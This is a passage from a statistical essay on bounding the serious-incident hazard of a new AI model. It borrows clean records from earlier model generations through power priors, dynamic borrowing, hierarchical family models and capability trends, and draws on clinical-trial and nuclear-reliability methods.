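and the bound is 0.0092. These are the figures for a growth ratio of 2, where hazard doubles with each generation. For a clean record, giving a generation a weight of 1/2 is arithmetically the same as assuming that it had half the current model's hazard.

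People who discount old data usually mean that they are less certain it applies to the new case. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends a similar approach when a trial in children uses results from adults. The prior is centred on a benefit similar to the one seen in adults, but with more uncertainty around it. If a sponsor suspects that the benefit differs in a particular direction, the guidance suggests a separate parameter for that bias.

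Giving older exposure less weight and assuming that older models had a lower hazard lead to different estimates once there are incidents to count. Suppose the older models had 9 incidents in their 900 units, a rate of 0.01. With a weight of 1/4, these count as 2.25 incidents in 225 units, so the estimated rate is still 0.01, but less certain. If the assessor instead believes that the older models had a quarter of the current hazard, all 9 incidents count, in the equivalent of 225 current units, and the estimate for the current model is 0.04. With no incidents, both calculations give zero in 225 units and therefore the same bound.

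An assessor who halves the weight "to be cautious" is therefore relying on an unstated claim about hazard, which they should make explicit and defend. The bound of 0.0092 is right if hazard doubled with each generation, but if hazard tripled, the true confidence in that bound is 86%, not 95%.

A fixed fraction of a very large record is still very large. If generation 1 had logged 40,000 clean units instead of 400, its weight of 1/8 would leave 5,000, and the bound on the current model would fall to 0.0006, almost entirely because of a model three generations old. An assessor could prevent this by capping all older exposure together at the current model's own 100 units. The bound then could not fall below 0.015, however long the old record was.

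### Letting the data set the weight

Any fixed weight is open to dispute, so statisticians have developed methods that set the weight by comparing the old data with the new. Viele and colleagues call this *dynamic borrowing*. The old data get the most weight when they agree with the new data and the least when they conflict. In their example, 65 of 100 patients in an earlier trial responded to the standard treatment. Pooling them with 200 new patients gives a more accurate estimate than using the new patients alone if the true response rate is now between 58% and 73%. Outside that range, pooling makes the estimate less accurate, and dynamic methods test the new data for signs of such a change.

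The simplest method is *test-then-pool*. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes a version that compares old and new patients with Fisher's exact test and pools them at equal weight if they don't differ significantly. When no generation has had an incident, the test never finds a difference, so the developer pools all 1,000 units.

The test would be slow to respond even when incidents occur. Suppose generation 4 has one incident and the older models have none. If all the generations had the same hazard, a single incident would have a 100/1,000, or 10%, chance of occurring in generation 4. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the developer would keep pooling until generation 4 had a second incident. If the older models were harmless and generation 4 had a hazard of 0.01, there would be only a 26% chance of two or more incidents in its 100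 units.

A *commensurate prior* lets older exposure count in part, rather than fully or not at all. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that it centres the prior for the new rate on the old rate, and that a further parameter, τ, sets how closely the two should match. If the data show a gap between the rates, τ falls and the new estimate borrows less from the older exposure. Hazards of 0.0001 and 0.001 per unit differ by a factor of ten, but both will usually produce 100 units without an incident, so the data usually won't show the gap.

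An assessor can also estimate a power prior's weight, a, from the data. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes the *normalized power prior*, which treats a as unknown and gives it its own prior distribution. In the example, if every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, generation 4's 100 clean units raise the average weight on the older record from 0.50 to 0.56. Even an endless clean record for generation 4 would raise it only to 0.67. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, proved for normal and binomial data that a weight estimated this way does not settle at 1 even when the old and new data agree perfectly. The method is more restrained than test-then-pool, but the result depends mostly on the assessor's initial beliefs about the weight.

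*Robust mixture priors* can come much closer to full pooling. They combine an informed prior, based on the old data, with a vague prior that does not use that data. The assessor gives each a starting weight, and Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards whichever prior predicted the new data better.

Suppose the informed prior and the vague prior each start with a weight of 50%. The informed prior is the posterior distribution obtained by updating the flat prior on 900 clean units. Under it, the probability that the next 100 units are clean is 900/1,000, or 90%. The vague prior is a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 10, which has a mean hazard of 0.1. Under it, the same probability is 10/110, or 9%. If generation 4's 100 units are clean, the odds in favour of the informed prior rise by a factor of 9.9, and its weight goes from 50% to 91%.

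| Mean hazard under the vague prior | Final weight on the informed prior | 95% limit for generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64% | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.0060 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.0032 |

The vaguer the alternative, the closer the result comes to complete pooling. A prior with a mean hazard of 1 puts only 1% of its probability below 0.01, so it implies many incidents in 100 units, and a clean record is strong evidence against it. But a model with a hazard of 0.003 would also get through 100 units without an incident 74% of the time, even if its predecessors were harmless. The old record gains weight because the alternative was so pessimistic, and an assessor who claims to know very little about the new model ends up relying almost entirely on data from the old ones.

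Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), who work at the FDA, found a similar sensitivity in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* when they redesigned an asthma trial in adolescents that borrows from adults. To get the same performance with three vague priors, they had to give the adult data starting weights of 0.125, 0.043 and 0.0014, with the lowest weight for the vaguest prior. In the method they propose, the weight can't rise above its starting value, however well the old and new data agree. Their formulas for yes-or-no outcomes require at least one event and one non-event in the new data, so they don't work when the new data contain no incidents.

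Whichever of these methods is used, if the records contain no incidents, someone still has to decide beforehand how far apart the hazards could be. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about clinical trials in general. Each method works well for some sizes of conflict between old and new data and poorly for others, so the choice has to be based on knowledge from outside the data.

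The FDA's draft guidance recognises that dynamic methods can protect against such conflicts, but it still tells sponsors to judge the relevance of old data themselves, using factors such as how recent the data are and what has changed since. It also says sponsors should justify the amount of borrowing in advance, express it as an effective number of patients, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. It adds that choosing the method before seeing the old results can be an advantage, but an AI developer usually can't do this because it already knows that its older models' records are clean.

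Wang and colleagues also calculate a *tipping point*, the smallest weight on the old data that would still support the decision. The same calculation works for incident-free records. Suppose a regulator will approve generation 4 if the 95% bound on its hazard is at most 0.01. That takes about 300 effective units, so the older models' 900 units have to supply 200, at an average weight of 0.22. The developer has to show that, averaged over their use, the older models had at least 22% of the current model's hazard. If the three older models were equally hazardous, the current model could be at most 4.5 times as hazardous as each of them.

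## Treating the generations as a family

Anyone who discounts old exposure has to decide how much the generations' hazards could differ. *Partial pooling* makes that decision part of a statistical model, called a hierarchical model. Each generation has its own hazard, drawn from a common distribution that the assessor learns about from the records. The older models' incident-free use suggests what hazards this developer's models tend to have, and the assessor starts from there when judging the newest one.

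Partial pooling relies on *exchangeability*, which means the assessor has no reason, before seeing the records, to expect any one generation to be safer than another. Exchangeable generations can still have different hazards. *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) gives the example of two versions of a software-based telephone switch. An engineer may be sure that one is more reliable than the other and still have no idea which. If four generations are exchangeable, each has a one-in-four chance of being the most hazardous.

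### From old records to the new model

A gamma distribution is a convenient choice for the family. Let θ be its mean and k its shape. The standard deviation is θ/√k, so a large k means that the generations are much alike. Averaging exp(−λT) over this distribution gives the chance that one generation gets through T units without an incident:

P(no incidents in T) = (1 + θT/k)^(−k).

The assessor also needs a prior for the family's own parameters. In the four-generation example, suppose the assessor sets k = 1, so the standard deviation equals the mean, and gives three values of θ equal probability. Generation 4 is about to come out, and the three older models have 400, 300 and 200 clean units.

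| Family mean θ | Probability before | Chance of three clean records | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33.3% | 46% | 96.5% |
| 0.01 | 33.3% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 0.004% | under 0.01% |

The third column is the product of the formula's results for the three older models, and Bayes' theorem gives the fourth column. Generation 4 is a new draw from the updated family. Its expected hazard has fallen from 0.037 to 0.0013, and its chance of completing its first 100 units without an incident has risen from 50% to 89%. Once it completes those 100 units, its record updates the estimates of both the family mean and its own hazard.

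Complete pooling and no pooling are the two extremes of this model. As k grows, the spread shrinks to zero and the formula approaches exp(−θT), the result for generations that share one hazard. As k falls towards zero, the older records provide less and less information about θ. With k = 0.1, an older model has an 85% chance of completing 400 units without an incident if θ is 0.001, and a 55% chance if θ is 0.1. Its clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the family is good, and the assessor has to rely on the new model's own use. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) describes the same two limits for a hierarchical model of normally distributed data, with complete pooling at zero spread and no pooling at infinite spread.

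### Shrinkage

Partial pooling moves each generation's estimate away from its own record and towards the family mean. This movement is called *shrinkage*. If the assessor knows θ and k, the estimated hazard of a generation with T clean units is

k / (k/θ + T).

The family therefore counts as k incidents in k/θ units of exposure. With θ = 0.01 and k = 1, that is one incident in 100 units. Generation 1, with 400 incident-free units, gets an estimate of 0.002. Generation 4, with 100, gets 0.005, halfway between the family mean and its own observed rate of zero. When Generation 4 was released, it had no exposure, so its estimate was the family mean, 0.01.

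The estimate for the newest model therefore depends most on the other generations. *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) derives the same pattern for groups of different sizes, with the smallest group shrunk the most. Bindoff (2026), in *A Flat Connection*, measures this dependence with a "prior fraction", the share of the information about a group that comes from the family instead of the group's own data. In the example, this fraction is 20% for generation 1. For generation 4, it is 100% on release day and 50% after 100 units.

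### Why one long record isn't enough

Under complete pooling, more exposure always tightens the bound, but when the generations are treated as a family, one generation's record can tighten it only so far. Even if generation 1 ran forever without an incident, so that the assessor knew its hazard was zero, the assessor would have seen only one draw from the family.

The formula limits how much evidence clean records can provide about the mean hazard θ, however long they run. When T is very large, (1 + θT/k)^(−k) is close to a constant times θ^(−k), so doubling the mean hazard makes the clean record less likely by a factor of 2^k. That factor is only 2 for one record and 8 for three. Under complete pooling, 400 clean units reduce the odds of θ = 0.02 against θ = 0.01 by a factor of 55, and the factor keeps growing with exposure.

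With the three equally likely values of θ, a single predecessor with an infinitely long incident-free record would leave generation 4's expected hazard at 0.0027. The three actual predecessors, with a combined exposure of only 900 units, lower it to 0.0013. The number of generations limits what an assessor can learn about the next one, and a developer can't increase that number by running an old model for longer.

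Littlewood and Wright saw a practical difficulty for software. Estimating how similar a family's members are requires data on many members, but companies usually have a lot of data on only a few. AI developers have the same problem, with enormous numbers of requests but few models.

### Perfect and imperfect products

Littlewood and Wright built their model to find out how much a good record with earlier products should increase confidence in a new one. Each product has its own probability of failure on demand, drawn from a family distribution with unknown parameters. The assessor must state three beliefs in advance: the family's average reliability, how widely its members differ, and how confident the assessor is about both. The paper focuses on the case where no product has failed, because no other record could justify more confidence.

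Its simplest example has two types of product. A product is either perfect, with no chance of failing, or imperfect, with a known failure probability ε on each demand. An unknown fraction φ of the family is perfect. If the prior for φ is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the odds that a new product is perfect start at a/b. Each predecessor that turns out to be perfect adds 1 to a, so after j of them the odds are (a + j)/b. The record has multiplied the odds by

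(a + j)/a.

This is the most that j predecessors can contribute, because it assumes the assessor is certain they are perfect. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the new product starts with a 1/2 chance of being perfect. Three perfect predecessors multiply the odds by 4, which raises that chance to 4/5. To reach 95%, the assessor would need 18 perfect predecessors.

Real predecessors have finite records, but the limit is easy to approach. Suppose an imperfect AI model has a hazard of 0.01 and the prior for φ is uniform. The probability that the next model is perfect depends on how many older models supplied the 900 clean units:

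| Older models | With 900 clean units in total | With unlimited clean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 (400, 300 and 200 units) | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 9 (100 units each) | 85.6% | 90.9% |

The three older models in the running example already provide almost all they can. Another million clean units on them would add less than two percentage points.

Spreading a fixed amount of exposure across more products can weaken the evidence. Littlewood and Wright worked out the case of two predecessors that share a fixed number of demands. If the assessor expects perfection to be rare enough, one long clean record is stronger evidence than two short ones, because a short record can't show convincingly that a product is perfect. With 900 units of exposure and a hazard of 0.01 for imperfect models, an even split is better as long as the assessor expects more than about 1% of models to be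 perfect.

The shape of the prior matters more. Any prior with a = b gives the new product an even chance of being perfect before its predecessors are considered. After three perfect predecessors, that chance rises only to 57% with a = b = 10, because the assessor was already fairly sure that about half of all products are perfect. It rises to 80% with a = b = 1 and to 97% with a = b = 0.1. The last prior implies that nearly all products are perfect or nearly all are imperfect, so each one is strong evidence about the rest.

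As a and b approach zero, the model becomes complete pooling. The assessor is certain that every product has the same failure probability but doesn't know whether it is zero or ε. Littlewood and Wright call this interpretation rather absurd. To get the full benefit of the old exposure, an assessor has to be certain that the products are all equally reliable while knowing almost nothing about how reliable they are.

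### Three products with ten million clean demands each

The paper's second example allows any failure probability between 0 and 1. The family is a beta distribution whose unknown parameters, a and b, now describe the failure probabilities. Three earlier products have each completed 10 million demands without a failure, and the assessor wants the chance that a fourth will do the same. The results for four of the paper's priors are as follows.

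| Prior belief about the family | No data | Three clean predecessors | The product's own 10 million clean demands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a between 0 and 1, b between 1 and 2 | 6% | 75% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Average failure probability at most 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 75% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Average failure probability at most 1 in 100,000 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Family distribution almost exactly known | 87.0% | 87.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

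Littlewood and Wright conclude that earlier products can improve confidence in a new one "only modestly" compared with the new product's own record, which is much more informative in every row. In the last two rows, the earlier products add almost nothing because the assessor already had firm beliefs about the family.

"Modestly" understates the gain in the first row, where the predecessors raise the chance of success from 6% to 75%. This increase matters to a developer deciding whether to release a new AI model, because on release day the model has no record of its own from general use. Even so, a 25% chance of failure would be unacceptable if the failure were a serious incident. The predecessors also help once the new product has a record. In the first row, they cut the remaining chance of failure from about 4% to 1%, at little or no extra cost.

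The 75% figure recurs under several quite different priors. The paper conjectures that, as the records grow longer, the chance that a new product runs without failure for as long as its j predecessors did approaches j/(j + 1), or 3/4 for three predecessors. The reason is that a product from a beta family gets through X demands without failure with a probability roughly proportional to X^(−a). If all values of a from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the chance that j products all get through X demands is about 1/(j ln X). The new product's chance is the result for j + 1 products divided by the result for j, which gives j/(j + 1) because ln X cancels out.

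Complete pooling with a flat prior also gives 75% here, since 30 million clean demands are three quarters of the 40 million total. The two methods give different results when the old records are longer. If each predecessor had completed a billion clean demands instead of 10 million, the new product's chance of completing its first 10 million cleanly would be 99.7% under complete pooling and about 79% under the family model. In the family model, a hundred times as much evidence from the same three products therefore adds four percentage points.

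### Two-stage models in nuclear power

Engineers have used family models for decades to estimate how often equipment fails in nuclear plants. One plant may have run a pump for only a few thousand hours, while similar plants have run the same kind of pump for much longer. In *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, Kaplan (1983) proposed using Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a general distribution of failure rates and then to adapt it to a particular machine. *Bayesian Analysis of Piping Leak Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* applies the method to pipe leaks in American nuclear plants. The general distribution covers differences between plants in construction, operation and maintenance.

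*Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005) reports that such two-stage models are standard practice in the German reliability database ZEDB and the Swedish T-Book. An earlier conference version (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) examines what happens as the observation time at every plant grows without limit. The assessor eventually knows each plant's failure rate, but the number of plants stays the same. With only about ten plants, the prior for the family's parameters still affects the answer however long the plants are observed, and few AI developers have even ten generations of comparable models.

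The paper also found that results can depend on apparently technical choices. With a gamma family, the likelihood of its two parameters has no peak and runs along an endless ridge, so an analyst has to cut off the range of the parameters somewhere. Different plausible cut-offs changed the results by up to a factor of five. With a lognormal family, the likelihood did have a peak in the data the paper tested, so the choice of cut-off made little difference. An AI developer that used a gamma family would have to show that its bound did not come from its choice of cut-off.

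A plant's own record eventually outweighs the records of the other plants in its family. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, worked through an invented case in which four plants have between 5 and 25 failures per 1,000 hours and a fifth has none. After the fifth plant's first 100 hours, including the other plants raises its expected failure rate by 18%. After 1,000 hours the increase is about 5%, and after 10,000 it has practically disappeared. The other plants raise the estimate because they have had failures, whereas including a family of AI models without incidents lowers the expected incident rate of a new model.

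*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) raises two objections to two-stage models. First, the assessor has to give a probability to every possible value of the family's parameters, and few people can realistically describe their beliefs about how the reliabilities of several systems are related. Second, the assessor has to show that the old systems are similar enough to the new one. This is straightforward for nominally identical systems in identical environments but often hard for software. For example, a manufacturer might cite the use of similar protection systems in several industries, although the systems differ in important ways. The paper's own method doesn't require a full prior, only the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

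Both objections apply strongly to AI models. A developer can point out that the same team built each generation with similar methods and safeguards, and Littlewood and Wright accept such evidence as a reason to treat products as similar. But a new generation is usually also more capable, and for many classes of incident that difference may matter most.

### The spread between generations

Since all the observed rates are zero, the record can't show how much the generations differ. A simpler method from 1987 estimates the family's mean and spread directly from the failure counts, but Bunea and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when every count is zero or when there are only two plants.

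A full hierarchical model still gives an answer with all-zero data, but the assessor's prior for the spread largely determines that answer. The release-day example used k = 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of k, with the same three equally likely family means and 900 clean units.

| Spread between generations | Chance of the clean record | Expected hazard of generation 4 | Chance that its first 100 units are clean |
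|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete pooling) | 14% | 0.0010 | 90% |
| Moderate (k = 1) | 16% | 0.0013 | 89% |
| Wide (k = 0.1) | 40% | 0.019 | 84% |

The clean record is about equally likely with no spread and with moderate spread. It is about three times as likely with wide spread, because most generations in such a family are almost harmless and a few are very dangerous. Three clean generations are therefore weak evidence that the spread is wide, and if it is, we can infer little about the fourth generation from them.

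An assessor may be unsure whether the generations are identical or vary widely. If the assessor starts with a 1% probability that they vary widely, generation 4's expected hazard is 0.0015. A starting probability of 10% gives 0.0054, and 50% gives 0.014. The highest estimate is about nine times the lowest, even though all three use the same record.

Collecting more exposure on the same few generations is an inefficient way to estimate how much generations differ. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019) compared several priors on simulated data and found the variance between groups difficult to estimate with only five groups. Adding more groups improved the estimates more than making each group larger. Those data contained variation within them, which a record of zeros lacks. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* finds that when the spread between groups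 is close to zero, the prior determines the shape of the spread's posterior distribution. Old exposure is worth most when the spread is that small, so a developer that wants nearly full credit for it has to justify its prior for values near zero.

A wide spread also makes the expected hazard a poor summary. In the last row of the table, generation 4 has an 84% chance of a clean start, yet the expected number of incidents in its first 100 units is 1.9. The average is high because there is a small chance that the model is very dangerous. Littlewood and Wright found that two assessors can rank systems differently depending on the measure. After the same clean record, one of their priors gives a much higher average failure probability than another, but also a better chance of surviving the next 10 million demands. A developer should therefore report both the expected hazard and the chance of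 another clean period.

### When the generations come in order

The most serious problem with treating AI generations as a family is that they arrive in order of capability. An assessor who thinks more capable models are more likely to cause a given class of incident expects generation 4 to be the most hazardous of the four. A statistical model that assumes exchangeability gives each generation the same one-in-four chance of being the most hazardous, so this assessor should not use one.

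Assuming exchangeability may be reasonable for some incidents. If a leak depends on the company's storage system, the model's capability has little effect on how likely it is. An assessor might also think that improvements in training and safeguards are about as likely to lower the hazard as new abilities are to raise it. But the assessor has to consider whether exchangeability holds for that class of incident, and a clean record can't confirm that it does.

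If hazard has been rising, shrinkage pulls the newest model's estimate towards those of its weaker predecessors. Suppose hazard triples with each generation and generation 4 has a hazard of 0.01. The first three then have hazards of about 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.0033, which average 0.0016. Even if the assessor knew these three figures exactly, using a family with that average would make generation 4's expected hazard on release day about a sixth of its true value. With k = 1, the assessor would assign only a 0.2% chance to a hazard of 0.01 or higher.

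Generation 4's own record would correct this slowly, because the family counts as one incident in about 620 units. A model with a hazard of 0.01 has one incident on average in its first 100 units. If generation 4 has exactly one, its estimated hazard rises only to 0.0028, although its observed rate is 0.01. Shrinkage normally keeps an assessor from reading too much into a short record, but here it pulls an accurate rate toward a family rate that is too low.

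Allowing a wider spread between generations weakens this pull without correcting its direction. The assessor accepts that generation 4 could differ greatly from its predecessors, but still has no more reason to expect it to be the worst of the four than the best.

A model that links each version to the one before it takes some account of their order. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a study for Finland's nuclear safety authority, does this for software that engineers repair after each failure. The new version's log-odds of failure equal the old version's plus a random change. In the study's example, a typical change multiplies or divides the odds by about seven. The first three versions fail after 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tests respectively, and the fourth passes 400 tests without failing. The model gives a 95% upper limit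 of 0.0020 on the current failure probability. Counting only the last 400 tests would give 0.0075, and treating all 4,900 tests as one record would give about 0.0016.

In this chain the latest predecessor matters most, which suits AI models that developers build from earlier ones. But the example centres its random changes on zero, so a new version is as likely to be better as worse. Korhonen and colleagues also warn that the results may depend strongly on how the analyst models the link. An assessor who expects hazard to rise has to add a trend, and the clean record gives little information about how steep to make it.

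Littlewood and Wright knowingly left out any trend from one product to the next, and they described this choice as conservative. They had in mind a trend towards greater reliability, so ignoring it made new products look worse than they might be. But if AI models become more hazardous as they become more capable, ignoring that trend makes the newest model look safer than it is.

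## Letting hazard change with capability

An assessor who expects stronger models to be more dangerous can add a trend to the family model. Let c_g be generation g's score on some measure of capability. The hazard of generation g is then given by

log λ_g = α + β × c_g + u_g.

The *level*, α, is the log hazard of a model whose capability score is zero. The *slope*, β, is the change in log hazard for each extra point of capability. The deviation, u_g, allows a generation to be more or less hazardous than its capability would suggest, and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The choice of capability score affects the answer because it determines how far apart the generations are. In the four-generation example, if generation 1 scores zero and each later generation scores one point more, the growth ratio r is exp(β), apart from the deviations. A slope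 of 1.1 then roughly triples the hazard with each generation.

The simpler methods are special cases of this model.

| Slope β | Deviation σ | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Complete pooling |
| 0 | Above 0 | Partial pooling of exchangeable generations |
| Known | 0 | Effective exposure with a known growth ratio |
| Any | Very large | No pooling |

The deviations matter even if an assessor knows the trend exactly. If the trend predicts a hazard of 0.01 for generation 4 and σ is 0.7, the true hazard could easily be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.04. The calculations below omit the deviations, so they overstate how informative the older exposure is.

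Cancer researchers use almost the same equation to look for a safe dose of a new drug. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* describes a version in which the log-odds of a serious side effect equal a level plus a slope times the logarithm of the dose, and the researchers choose priors for both. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* also tests a version that forces the slope to be positive, so that a higher dose can never be safer. A dose-finding trial aims for a chosen rate of side effects, so it normally produces some from which researchers can estimate the slope, but a developer with a clean record has no incidents to estimate it from.

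### Why a clean record can't reveal the slope

Without deviations, the chance of a clean record in the four-generation example is

exp(−λ₁ × S), where S = 400 + 300r + 200r² + 100r³.

For any value of r, a low enough λ₁ makes a clean record almost certain. The chance of a clean record is 99% in every row of the next table.

| Growth ratio r | Generation 1 hazard, per million units | Generation 4 hazard, per million units |
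|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 19 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 81 |

All four rows fit the record equally well, although generation 4 is more than a hundred times as hazardous in the last row as in the first. The slope is therefore *not identifiable* from these data. More incident-free exposure wouldn't help, because an assessor could lower the hazards in every row until they all fit equally well again.

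Standard regression software can't produce best-fitting estimates in this situation. *ppmlhdfe* (2019), which describes a program for analysing counts of events, explains that such estimates may not exist if the fit keeps improving as a coefficient goes to infinity. With a clean record, the fit keeps improving as the level α falls, whatever the slope. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes the same difficulty for models of software failures, whose parameters analysts can't estimate without failure data. Bayesian versions avoid this problem by using a prior based on expert opinion or on past data, such as data from an earlier version of the software.

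Some methods produce a slope from data like these, but the slope can be meaningless. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) shows how an adjustment to the equations can keep the estimates finite. In the four-generation example, such an adjustment gives a growth ratio of about 1.6. If the exposures ran in the opposite order, from 100 units for generation 1 to 400 for generation 4, the ratio would be about 0.64. Neither case has any incidents, so the apparent rise or fall in hazard comes entirely from how much customers used each model.

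### Three possible growth ratios

Suppose an assessor thinks that r is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 10. The effective exposures are 1,000, 214.8 and 123.4 units, and the 95% bounds on generation 4's hazard are 0.0030, 0.0139 and 0.0243. To combine these bounds, the assessor also needs a prior for the hazard.

A flat prior on generation 4's hazard might seem the natural choice. For each r, averaging the chance of a clean record over that prior gives

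∫ exp(−λ₄E) dλ₄ = 1/E,

which is 0.00100 for r = 1, 0.00466 for r = 3 and 0.00810 for r = 10. Dividing each figure by their total gives updated probabilities of 7%, 34% and 59%. The 95% bound is the value of λ that solves

0.07 × exp(−1,000λ) + 0.34 × exp(−214.8λ) + 0.59 × exp(−123.4λ) = 0.05,

which is about 0.021.

A second assessor puts the flat prior on generation 1's hazard instead. The same average is now 1/S, and S is 1,000 for r = 1, 5,800 for r = 3 and 123,400 for r = 10. The updated probabilities are 85%, 15% and 1%, and the bound falls to 0.0056. The two assessors use the same record, possible growth ratios and starting probabilities, but their bounds differ by a factor of almost four. A flat prior on one of the middle generations gives results in between.

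| Generation with the flat prior | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | 95% bound for generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (current) | 7% | 34% | 59% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 30% | 46% | 24% | 0.016 |
| 2 | 63% | 32% | 5% | 0.010 |
| 1 (oldest) | 85% | 15% | 1% | 0.0056 |

When the flat prior is on generation 4, a higher growth ratio r means the older models were safer. This makes their 900 clean units more probable, so the record counts in favour of a high r. When the flat prior is on generation 1, a higher r means the newer models are more dangerous, which makes their clean units less probable, so the record counts against a high r.

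A flat prior can also favor or disfavor a rising hazard, depending on which generation it applies to. It is a gamma distribution with a = 1, so it acts like one imaginary incident in that generation. A real incident in generation 4 would be evidence that hazard is rising. If exactly one incident occurred in the 1,000 units, the chance that it was in generation 4 would be 10% for r = 1, 47% for r = 3 and 81% for r = 10. These chances are in the same proportions as the first assessor's updated probabilities of 7%, 34% and 59%. The second assessor has in effect imagined an incident in generation 1, which would be evidence against a rising hazard.

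The disagreement shrinks if the prior gives more weight to very low hazards, because it then acts like a smaller fraction of an incident. With a = 0.1, the updated probabilities for r = 1, 3 and 10 are 29%, 34% and 36% if the prior is on generation 4, and 41%, 34% and 25% if it is on generation 1. As a approaches zero, both sets approach the starting probabilities of one third each, so in the limit the clean record provides no information about the slope.

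An assessor should therefore check what the prior implies for every generation. If the flat prior on generation 1 allows hazards of up to 0.1 incidents per unit of exposure, a growth ratio of 10 allows hazards of up to 100 in generation 4, which is implausible for a model on sale. The assessor could also report a separate bound for each growth ratio. A cautious regulator might then use 0.0243, the bound for the highest growth ratio the assessor considers plausible.

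### Other evidence about the slope

Information about the slope has to come from outside the record of serious incidents, and each source requires an extra assumption. Minor incidents are more common than serious ones, but using their growth assumes that the same fraction of them turn serious in every generation. Near misses are closer to serious incidents, but using them assumes that people notice and report the same share in every generation. Zhao and colleagues doubt this for self-driving cars, where the usual measure is how often a human driver takes over. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a real danger, and as the software improves they may trust it more and watch it less closely. Test results, such as how often successive AI models behave dangerously, are available before release, but using them assumes that hazard in real use grows by the same factor as failures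 in the tests.

Suppose the four generations had 4, 6, 8 and 8 minor incidents, such as deletions of files that customers could restore. The rates double each generation, from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 per unit. If serious incidents follow the same trend, r is 2 and the bound on generation 4's serious hazard is 0.0092. But with only 26 minor incidents, the 95% interval for r is about 1.4 to 2.9, which gives bounds from 0.0054 to 0.013. If the fraction of incidents that are serious also doubles with each generation, because more capable models do more damage when they fail, r is 4 and the bound is 0.017.

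### Thresholds

A model below a certain capability can't cause some classes of incident at all, whereas a smooth trend assumes that weaker models always have some hazard. For example, a model that can't find or exploit a flaw in a bank's software won't break into the bank that way, however many hours customers spend using the model.

If the threshold lies between generations 3 and 4, the first three models would have had clean records regardless of generation 4's hazard. Their 900 units of exposure therefore provide no information about that hazard, and the bound is 0.030. Under a smooth trend, those units still count as 23.4 units of current exposure even with a growth ratio of 10.

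An assessor may not know where the threshold is. Suppose generation 4 is above it, and each of the four generations is equally likely to be the first above it. Every model above the threshold has the same hazard, and the assessor gives that hazard a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 100, which has a mean of 0.01.

| First generation that can cause an incident | Relevant clean units | Chance of a clean record | Updated probability |
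|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 600 | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 300 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 51% |

The clean record raises the probability that only generation 4 is dangerous from 25% to 51%. The 95% limit on generation 4's hazard is 0.012, compared with 0.015 if the assessor used the same prior but ignored the older models.

Now suppose the three older models had logged a hundred times as much clean exposure, or 90,000 units. The probability that only generation 4 is dangerous rises to 98%, and the limit rises to almost 0.015. The extra exposure loosens the limit on the newest model because it suggests that the older models couldn't have caused an incident.

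An incident-free record can't show whether hazard is zero below some capability threshold or rises smoothly from a very low level. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) examines a similar problem, in which some zeros come from a process that can't produce events and others from one that produces them at random. When every count is zero, the data can't distinguish the two. The developer therefore has to work out which steps an incident would require and test which of its models could complete each one. If no older model could complete a necessary step, the developer should leave their exposure out of the pool.

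### The case for falling hazard

Newer models may also be safer. Developers study test failures and minor incidents, then add safeguards and train later models to avoid repeating them. Some serious incidents are mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and a more competent model should make fewer of them. The slope is the net effect of these changes. If new abilities triple the hazard with each generation while training and safeguards halve it, r is 1.5.

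An assessor with no opinion about whether hazard rises or falls might give growth ratios of 1/3, 1 and 3 equal probability. The bound on generation 4's hazard is then 0.013 with a flat prior on generation 4's hazard and 0.0028 with a flat prior on generation 1's. The assessor must therefore still choose which generation's hazard gets the flat prior.

Software engineers have assumed falling hazard for decades. Their *reliability growth models* describe how failures become rarer as programmers find and fix bugs. Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, reviews the main ones, starting with the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972. The software begins with N bugs, each of which adds φ to the failure rate. Every failure exposes one bug, which the programmers remove, so the rate before the i-th failure is

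φ × (N − i + 1).

If 10 bugs each contribute 0.001 to the rate, it starts at 0.010, falls to 0.009 after one repair and reaches zero after ten. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) lists the model's assumptions, including that repairs are instant and introduce no new faults, and that the software operates the same way in tests as in production.

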